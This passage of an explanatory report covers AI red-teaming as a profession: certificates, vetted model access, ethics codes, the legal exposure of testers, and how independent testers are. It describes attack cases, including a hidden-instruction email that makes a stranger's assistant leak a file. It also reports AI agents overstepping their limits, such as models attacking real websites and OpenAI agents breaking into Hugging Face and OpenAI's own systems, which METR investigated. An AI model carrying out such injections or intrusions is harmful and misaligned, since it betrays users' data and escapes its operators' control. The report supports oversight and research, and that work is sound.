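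The OSCP now has direct successors for AI. OffSec's *Advanced AI Red Teaming* describes the OSAI+, a 24-hour exam in which candidates attack a simulated company that runs AI agents while an OffSec employee watches remotely. Candidates may use any notes or tools, and OffSec strongly encourages them to use AI chatbots, which most of its exams forbid. The first exams were in July 2026. The training platform Hack The Box had launched a seven-day practical exam in April, with a curriculum it developed with Google, according to its *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026).

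GIAC, the certification arm of the security training company SANS Institute, has two certificates that an employer could easily confuse. The Offensive AI Analyst certificate shows that holders can use AI to carry out attacks, such as by writing phishing emails with it (GIAC). The AI Penetration Tester certificate is for people who attack AI systems, and it does not go on general sale until February 2027 (GIAC).

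ISC2, the nonprofit association behind the CISSP, is preparing a broad AI security certificate. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) quotes ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, as saying in October that it "doesn't even have a name yet." ISC2 planned a pilot exam for 3,000 volunteers in December. Only one of the exam's six subject areas mentions testing. Candidates need four years of paid experience, including two in cybersecurity, unless they already hold a CISSP or one of several other ISC2 certificates. The Melbourne lawyer who led Gray Swan's Arena and most biologists would probably not qualify.

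| Certificate | Issuer | Exam | Available | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecAI+ | CompTIA | Up to 60 questions in an hour, some of them practical | February 2026 | Securing AI and using it in security work |
| Offensive AI Expert | Hack The Box | Seven-day practical | April 2026 | Attacking AI systems |
| OSAI+ | OffSec | 24-hour practical | July 2026 | Attacking AI systems |
| Offensive AI Analyst | GIAC | 56 questions in two hours, with practical tasks | 2026 | Attacking with AI |
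| AI Platform Security | GIAC | 54 questions in two hours, with practical tasks | July 2026 | Securing AI applications |
| AI Penetration Tester | GIAC | Practical tasks | February 2027; already on presale with a course | Attacking AI systems |
| AI security management | ISACA | Computer-based | Now, to holders of the CISSP or ISACA's CISM | Managing AI security |
| Not yet named | ISC2 | Pilot in December 2026 | Expected early 2027 | Securing AI |
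| Arena training certificates | Gray Swan | Linked to its online training | October 2026 | Attacking AI systems |

In *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*, Korinchak (2026) found no single best certificate, because the choice depends on whether someone defends, attacks or governs AI systems.

All of these are essentially security certificates. None is designed to show that someone can judge whether a chatbot's answer about a virus would work, or whether its advice could harm a suicidal teenager. Their coverage of attacks on AI can also be narrow. GIAC's seven published objectives for AI penetration testers cover prompt injection, scouting a target and attacks on infrastructure, but not working out how many attempts a test needs or checking an automated judge, two skills that set model testing apart from other security work.

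The National Research Council's 2013 concern about outdated standards applies even more strongly to AI certificates. ISC2 updates its existing exams every three years, and CompTIA expects to retire the first version of SecAI+ about three years after its launch. Three years before that launch, the DAN jailbreak was only a few weeks old, so questions about particular attacks will become outdated quickly. The principle of giving an assistant no more power than it needs should last longer.

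### Who sells the training?

ISC2 comes closest to being an independent standard-setter, though it also sells courses. About 10,000 professionals answered its surveys on what the work involves, and it will use the pilot to check whether the exam measures competence reliably and fairly. CompTIA consulted more than 400 experts on SecAI+ and released its own study products for the exam, according to its *Where AI and cybersecurity converge*.

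The practical exams come from companies that teach the material. OffSec's course starts at $1,749, Hack The Box sells its exam through an annual subscription, and buyers of GIAC's AI Penetration Tester presale must also buy a SANS course. Gray Swan awards its training certificates for learning on its own platform. An exam can still be good when the company behind it teaches the material. OffSec taught the course for the OSCP, and employers came to respect that certificate because it was hard to pass.

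Training companies have a reason to make exams easy, since students who pass advertise the course. In *Making frogs purr*, a blogger who took an AI security exam from Practical DevSecOps complains that nobody supervised it and that he could have passed by copying commands from the lessons, though the company required his passport before issuing the certificate. This is one irritated customer's account, but buyers can't easily tell from an exam's name whether it is demanding. The US government's training catalog also lists a private firm's AI red-team certificate (CISA, *Certified AI Penetration Tester*), and employers may take the listing as stronger evidence of quality than it is.

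### Do employers ask for them?

There is little evidence so far that employers care about AI red-teaming certificates. In Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026), Beale, who runs the organization that will sell the credential, said that for six months an AI credential had been among the first things people asked him about. Hack The Box says that AI expertise is becoming a requirement for senior red-teaming jobs, and Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming*, an advertisement for another certificate, cites median pay of nearly $178,000 in the field. Both claims are about the skill, which an employer can want without caring about a certificate.

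Older security certificates show how demand might develop. David Gadd, a recruiter, told Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers* that companies increasingly use certificates as a barrier to entry, because the software that sorts applications searches for their names. But Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) found that many managers saw no value in a long list of certificates. A new certificate can therefore become a requirement once enough job advertisements name it, whether or not its holders do better work. Counting those advertisements would test demand well. CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, an earlier study, did this for general AI certificates and noted that little data existed on who completed them and what happened to those people afterward.

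Among credentials, contest results have the best evidence of leading to work. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors directly from the Arena's players, along with several full-time employees (Gray Swan, 2025). That is few for a community of thousands, and Gray Swan was promoting its training at the time, but paid work is stronger evidence than a survey answer.

### Vetted access as a kind of license

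A medical license lets its holder do things that are forbidden to everyone else, and AI companies have created something similar for security work. When Anthropic blocked penetration testing and red-teaming on Fable 5, it explained that the legitimate and harmful versions of this work differ only in who is doing it and who authorized it. A classifier can't check either from the request alone, but the company can if it vets people in advance.

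Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic merged two existing programs into a new three-tier Cyber Verification Program in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis and similar work | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities |
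| Red Team | Also authorized penetration testing and red-teaming | Organizations only |
| Specialized | The fewest restrictions, for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A small group of organizations authorized to test such systems |

Anthropic makes the decisions, and for the Specialized tier it vets each member together with the US government. Anthropic still applies its usage policy in full after approval.

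A doctor's license belongs to the doctor, but under this program Anthropic issues a business customer's "grant" to the organization, which assigns it to groups of its staff, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. A tester who leaves the company therefore loses that access. A public licensing board normally has to admit anyone who meets its published conditions, give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. A private company choosing its customers has no general duty to do any of this, and it can change its conditions at any time.

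These rules disadvantage independent testers most. Bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals, but only for the Defense tier, so a self-employed penetration tester would have to apply as an organization to use the models for the main part of the job. Researchers need a record of reported vulnerabilities, which is harder to build without the tools that established researchers have. Client confidentiality may exclude others. An earlier version of the program required customers to let Anthropic retain their data, which some consultancies' clients would not accept.

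These people could be missing a great deal. Participants in Project Glasswing, one of the two programs that Anthropic merged, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of some of its partners, but even a fraction of it would give approved organizations a large advantage over a lone hunter competing for the same bounties.

OpenAI has a comparable program, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic opened the first version of its own program. The newsletter's writer was blocked by Claude one morning and approved that afternoon. Fast approval helps honest researchers but leaves little time for a thorough check.

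The reported criteria for Anthropic's program concern an applicant's role, record and employer, not certificates, but that could change. In October 2026 the security firm SpecterOps and OpenAI launched a course on attacking and defending language models, which gives participants access to OpenAI's latest models (Lagonsin, 2026, *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*). If an AI company required a certificate for access to less restricted models, testers would need the certificate even if employers did not value it.

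### Codes of ethics

ISC2's code of ethics requires everyone it certifies to protect society, act honorably and legally, serve their clients competently, and protect the profession. If these duties conflict, the one listed earlier takes priority, so the public comes before the client. ISC2 can revoke the certificate of someone who breaks the code, though that person can still work in security. CREST, an industry body that accredits security testing firms, requires them to follow a code of conduct and can act on complaints against them.

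CREST published principles for AI in March 2026 and a charter in June, which more than 100 organizations have signed. It added an optional AI module to its penetration testing accreditation in July, and the first ten firms had passed by September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The module has more force than the charter because firms undergo an independent assessment. But it covers the responsible use of AI in penetration tests, so a firm could pass without ever having tested an AI model.

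An AI red-teamer who holds no ISC2 certificate and works for no CREST member is bound by neither organization's code. This is true of many people who do the work, including contest players, data-work contractors and biologists. The rules that carry a penalty for them are mostly contest rules, bounty terms and nondisclosure agreements. These can be strict, but platforms and clients write them partly to protect themselves. When a developer ignores a danger that a tester has found, ISC2's code clearly puts the public ahead of the client, whereas a nondisclosure agreement mainly requires silence.

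### Duties that security did not have to spell out

AI red-teamers also need rules for situations that the security codes never had to address, such as handling knowledge about weapons. A patch eventually makes a working exploit mostly harmless, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen. A careful tester would stop once an answer proved that the safeguard had failed, and would let very few people read the record. Bounties can discourage this restraint. Anthropic's 2024 program paid only for detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, so a tester who stopped early earned nothing.

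Testing for abusive content raises a different problem, because a successful test produces abusive content. To learn whether a model will write racist harassment or produce sexual images of a real person, the tester has to try to make it do so. Security testers avoid harming bystanders by filling a test system with invented customers, and AI red-teamers can often use invented victims. But possessing some kinds of material can be a crime whoever appears in it. A code would also have to say which tests are worth running, who may see the results and when to delete them.

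People who test AI agents have a duty to monitor the agents they start. Security has some experience with this, since the creator of the 1988 internet worm lost control of it, but an ordinary penetration tester's tools do not switch targets on their own. Anthropic's models did so when they went after real websites. Gray Swan enforces the duty by banning players who ignore a misbehaving agent, but the ban covers only its own contests, so a careless player can still look for work elsewhere.

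## What legal cover do AI red-teamers have?

AI red-teamers who test the wrong system, or test in the wrong way, can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Testers under contract have the company's permission, which defeats most of the claims the company could bring. Uninvited testers rely mainly on companies' promises not to take legal action and on a US Justice Department policy written for security research. The company's permission doesn't help with tests that might produce sexual images of children, because making such an image can itself be a crime.

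### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty for red-teamers who break an AI company's terms of service is a closed account, though the company can also sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues, many of whom test AI models themselves, knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly banned an artist who had reported that its product had a "visual plagiarism problem," and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. These cases come from the researchers' own circle and leave out people whom the terms had already deterred from testing.

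The second risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer crime law, which covers people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue, though victims usually have to show losses of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, holding that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court did not decide whether a written rule, such as a term of service, can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier can.

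Red-teamers also face risk under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright owners can sue over violations. A willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain is also a crime, which is a concern for anyone who tests in the hope of a bounty.

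A freelance tester in the United States who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot from her own paid account, without a contract or invitation, breaks the terms and may lose the account. A hacking claim looks weak after *Van Buren*, because she had permission to use the chatbot and saw only what it wrote for her, though the company could argue that its safeguards were a barrier. OpenAI made a similar accusation when it tried to get the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed, alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A claim under section 1201 also looks weak, since a refusal usually protects dangerous information, not a copyrighted work. It would be stronger if she extracted pages of a novel that the model had memorized.

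Next she emails a stranger a message containing hidden instructions, and the stranger's AI assistant sends her a private file. She now has data from an account she had no right to enter, which is close to what Congress meant by hacking. The stranger or the AI company might sue her, and a prosecutor could charge her. The AI company could not have made this lawful by inviting her, because it can't consent on behalf of its customers. She could have avoided most of the legal risk by opening two accounts and attacking one from the other. Some risk would remain because the assistant may connect to other companies' software. OpenAI tells participants in its public safety bounty to respect third parties' terms when they test such connections.

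A researcher who downloads an open-weight model and attacks it on her own computer has no account to lose, and because the developer has published the weights, she has no access controls to bypass. She must still follow the license. Under Llama 2's license, for instance, she loses the right to use the model if she uses its output in intellectual property litigation. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers favored Llama models partly because nobody could suspend them for the work. But she learns less about the products most people use, which have classifiers and monitoring around the model.

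| Test | Terms or license | CFAA | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from her own account | Breach, with a ban as the main danger | Weak claim | Weak claim, unless she extracts a copyrighted work |
| Prompt injection against a stranger | Breach, with a ban likely | Strong claim, and possible prosecution | Possible claim if she gets past a lock on the stranger's files |
| Prompt injection between her own accounts | Possible breach, unless a bounty permits it | Weak claim | Weak claim |
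| Open weights at home | License terms only | Hardly any risk | Hardly any risk |

### How security researchers won protection

Security testers have long relied on written authorization, which protects them only if the person who signs it has the authority to do so. In September 2019, deputies in Iowa arrested two testers who had broken into a county courthouse at the request of the state's court system. The sheriff argued that the state had no right to authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. A red-teamer who hijacks a stranger's AI assistant with the AI company's permission has much the same problem, because the company may not have the right to authorize it.

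Researchers without a contract gained some protection when companies began to publish disclosure policies with safe-harbor wording. GitHub, for example, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy, and it exempts researchers from some of its site rules. Before GitHub shares the substance of a report with another affected company, it also gets that company to commit to not taking legal action against the researcher. The Justice Department recommends safe harbors in its guidance on disclosure programs, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*.

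The Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 rule, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control*. Petitioners have to prove their case with evidence. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015 and have had to seek its renewal in every round since.

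In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote the policy's definition, which requires researchers to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, to try to avoid harming the public, and to use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind courts, state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, so a company can still sue a researcher whom the department would not charge. It doesn't cover other federal crimes, and a later administration can withdraw it. Its definition also fits some AI tests better than others. A prompt injection that steals files exploits a security flaw, but if a tester gets a chatbot to rank job applicants by race, the department may not regard that as a security flaw.

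Companies have borrowed the definition and sometimes adjusted it. IBM's (2025) safe harbor policy uses nearly the same words but adds IBM itself to the parties that research must avoid harming. A researcher whose findings would embarrass IBM might reasonably want legal advice on whether that counts as harm.

### A safe harbor for AI research

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments to outside researchers. Under the *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

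The *technical safe harbor* dealt with account bans, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent. Companies would try not to penalize researchers' accounts for good-faith research, offer an appeal when they did, and restore accounts they had closed by mistake. They would also agree not to use their own interests as a reason to block research. Researchers would have to stay within scope, report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing if they came across other people's private data.

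Both commitments would cover any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and bad advice, not just security flaws. The companies would also no longer have sole authority to decide who was acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision at the time, and a researcher can hardly rely on a promise if the company that made it also decides whether it applies.

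The obvious objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterward. Someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals would have broken the disclosure rules and could not claim protection. This answer works well for lawsuits, which take years anyway, but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off a user who keeps asking about pathogens. If the company waits for an appeal, an attacker may already have the information.

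For that reason Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys, so a company could trace misuse to the institution and hold it responsible. Meta has shared social media data with researchers similarly, through the University of Michigan. Under this system companies would no longer choose their own critics, but it would do little for hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them. It would also need enough staff to review applications. In 2024 some researchers who applied to companies' access programs never heard back, and Longpre and colleagues suspected that too few people were reading the applications.

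*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research," but left the boundaries vague. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. AI companies have since put more effort into vetting particular customers for less restricted models, which protects only the people they approve.

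### Why the Copyright Office refused

A separate proposal would have exempted research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems from section 1201. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, it would have covered research on harmful or undesirable outputs, including biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing ones. The Copyright Office rejected the proposal in October 2024.

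The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that trustworthiness mattered but suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it. She concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms," not from section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201." The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, had made a different recommendation.

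The refusal of a copyright exemption probably hurt testers less than it seemed to. Longpre and colleagues had described researchers complaining mostly about lost accounts, which fits Perlmutter's reasoning, and no copyright exemption can make a company restore an account. But the office did not declare that jailbreaking is lawful under section 1201. A company could still bring a claim under that section, and the tester would have to pay a lawyer to argue that jailbreaking is lawful, as Perlmutter's reasoning implies. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

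### What companies promise now

Safe harbors written for security tend to describe software flaws, so a company can offer one in good faith and still leave jailbreakers unprotected. HackerOne has tried to fill that gap with standard wording that covers people who study unintended behavior and outputs in AI systems. It launched this Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January, four years after introducing a similar statement for ordinary software (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbor was meant to build on the earlier statement and on the Justice Department's policy.

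HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a company adopting the standard wording declares good-faith research on its AI systems to be authorized and promises not to take legal action over it. HackerOne has a commercial reason to encourage this, since its customers' programs work better when hackers aren't afraid to join. Standard wording still helps testers, who would otherwise have to compare a different set of promises for every company. However, it binds only the companies that adopt it, not prosecutors or customers whose files a careless test exposes.

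Protection also tends to cover only work within a program's scope. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, so a hobbyist who jailbreaks ChatGPT can't count on the bounty's rules. An academic who does the same may be able to rely on wording that OpenAI added in 2024. Security bounties also limit scope, but the limits usually depend on which system the hacker attacks rather than on whether the finding is a security flaw or a dangerous answer.

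### When the answer itself is illegal

Security testers rarely produce anything that is illegal to possess, but someone who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit a serious crime as soon as it does.

In the United States, a red-teamer's legal cover for generating synthetic sexual images of children depends on the image. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the First Amendment protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. In response, Congress banned obscene synthetic depictions in 2003. Courts judge obscenity partly by community standards and by whether a work has serious artistic or scientific value. Mai, Heine and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) that nobody can tell from the image alone whether it meets that test. A tester therefore can't be sure before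 running a prompt whether the result will be legal, and federal law has no exemption for testing.

Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that it would do more red-teaming if there were less legal uncertainty. Its engineers depend on partners with the authority to handle child sexual abuse material and have to wait for their feedback. Anthropic said that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material but did not explain how.

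Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can probably combine the two. Developers could try to remove one of them from the training data, but preliminary results described by Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University suggest that this may not be enough. After her team filtered out about 94% of the training images of a concept, such as children, the model could still make a new combination, such as a child wearing glasses. In July 2026, researchers announced a way to check a model for illegal capabilities without generating any images, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. This may become the safest way to screen open models, but it is less useful for testing whether a company's filter would catch a finished image, because the filter needs an image to examine.

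Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for these tests. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, as it in effect did for security researchers, but it could later withdraw the letter. To keep out offenders who claim to be testers, she suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That seems sensible for material this harmful, though it would give independent researchers no more protection than they have today. In January 2026, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of people without their consent, she called for immediate hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

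Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in federal or state law as of November 2026. Mithani had reported a year earlier that Arkansas and other states make an exception for adversarial testing in their laws on possessing such material. The two accounts conflict on Arkansas, but a state exception would not protect anyone from federal charges.

Britain has gone further with Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets ministers give a defense to people they authorize to test whether AI can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. In November 2025 the Home Office explained in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so developers couldn't check whether their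 safeguards worked. Under the Act, the government can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees, suspend or withdraw the authorization, and make breaking the conditions an offense punishable by a fine. It plans to use the power for AI developers and for charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

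The section took effect on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers write the regulations that would contain the defense, and Parliament must approve them. Mai and colleagues reported in November that the arrangement was not yet operational. Once it is, testers will need approval before they start, whereas the Justice Department's policy protects researchers without prior approval.

The same Act creates an offense of making or possessing a tool adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. If a tester in England retrained an open-weights image model on her home computer to see how easily offenders could do the same, she could be guilty even if she deleted every picture. She would have a defense if she could prove that she did it to prevent or investigate crime.

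Britain's testing defense doesn't cover written information about weapons. US federal law punishes teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent crime or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one. An honest tester who gets such instructions from a chatbot and reports them to its developer has no such intent. Sending controlled technical data to a foreign colleague can still break export rules, and the June 2026 order on Fable 5 showed that officials may apply those rules to access to the model itself.

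British law gives testers less room. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. A biologist paid by OpenAI could produce a contract to explain a file of dangerous answers. A hobbyist would have to rely on notes and on having promptly reported the answers to the company. A copy of that report would help much more than a screenshot posted online.

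## How independent are the people who test AI models?

Most people who test AI models depend on the developer in some way. A contract gives testers legal protection and access to models the public can't use, but the developer usually decides what they may attack and who will read the results. Uninvited testers can choose their own targets and publish their findings, but they see only the finished product and may lose their accounts.

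### Six parts of independence

A tester who takes no money from a developer may still need its permission to publish, so it helps to break independence into questions that an outsider can check:

- **Who picks the tester?** A company that chooses can avoid testers known for finding a lot.
- **Who pays?** A tester who hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle.
- **Who sets the scope?** A tester can do an honest job on the wrong part of the system.
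- **Who controls access and time?** Two days with a chatbot and two months with an unguarded model are very different tests.
- **Who may publish?** A company can bury a finding that only it is allowed to release.
- **Can a bad result delay a release?** If not, the test may only describe a risk that the company has already decided to take.

In the table, "yes" means the tester has that kind of independence or power. The ratings are rough because terms vary between engagements.

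| Tester | Picked by someone other than the developer | Paid by someone else | Sets the scope | Controls access and time | Free to publish | Can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, if managers listen |
| Paid contractors | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Only through the client |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
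| Government institutes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly | Rarely |
| Uninvited outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, at some legal risk | No, because they test after release |

In-house staff do badly on most of these questions, yet they usually have the best chance of stopping a release, because they find problems while managers can still change the date. Outsiders occasionally have a larger effect. The report from Amazon's researchers led to Fable 5 being unavailable for nineteen days, but government officials made that decision, and the model was already on sale.

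### What security learned from tests that companies buy

In security, the firm that wants a penetration test usually chooses the testers, pays them, limits what they may attack and keeps the report private under a nondisclosure agreement. This works well when the firm wants to repair its own systems, because it gains nothing from a misleading report. It works less well when the firm needs a report to satisfy a customer or regulator, because it may benefit more from a lenient tester than a good one.

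Some sectors require testing, including the payment card industry. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Regulators approve the scope, and the largest banks must use outside testers. These rules limit or remove the tested firm's control over two of the six decisions.

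There is little evidence that compulsory testing makes firms safer, and there are well-known cases of box-ticking. The American retailer Target passed its payment card assessment in September 2013. About two months later, hackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its stores. The breach shows that a firm can satisfy its assessors and still be easy to hack, but it doesn't show that the rules are useless, since nobody knows how many other breaches they prevented.

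Better evidence on who should choose and pay the tester comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Those auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then polluted less.

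The effect might be smaller for AI, because a smokestack reading is easier to recheck than a red-team report. But the experiment changed several things at once, and an AI regulator could copy all of them.

### Government testers need an invitation too

Government institutes don't need developers' money, but in the United States and Britain they can test unreleased models only if developers share them.

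CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under the new agreements, officials can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites an official count of more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

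This kind of cooperation finds flaws. In 2025, CAISI discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own announcement.

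CAISI is less independent of politicians than of companies. It renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). In August 2026 the administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House then did not make the framework public (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

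In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at a Commerce Department center to report informally to a White House office. The article calls the center CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. If so, officials who might want to reward or punish a particular company now have direct access to the people who test its models.

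Britain's AI Security Institute has a strong record of finding jailbreaks, but it has little control over its access to models, as it discovered in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had now declined twice within a month to submit a model.

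The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies are again free to cooperate with the institute, but it still cannot require them to.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in unusual detail, as OpenAI had agreed at the outset they could. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

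METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used about $400,000 worth to analyze more transcripts than three people could have read. They therefore relied on a model that had itself supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' earlier misconduct during training and the later part of their break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned repairs.

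OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it supplied many more, for a total of about 1,300. To check how complete this set was, the investigators looked for the transcripts behind 100 random messages from the agents, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. That estimate is better evidence than OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete. The investigators could not search the company's records themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away.

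OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report except the general terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the confidential version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained. Readers can't see what was removed, but METR stated on the first page that, apart from the cuts it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

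Wijk and colleagues also admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and they write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing a fee does not remove this pressure, and few penetration testers would admit in writing that it affected their work.

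Their account of what the agents did in those few days is credible because they tested the data, but it is little help in predicting whether the same thing will happen again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether a company's remedy addresses the cause.

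### The accountability office's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without being invited to. The tests were similar to the undercover ones it has long run, such as trying to carry bomb parts past airport screeners.

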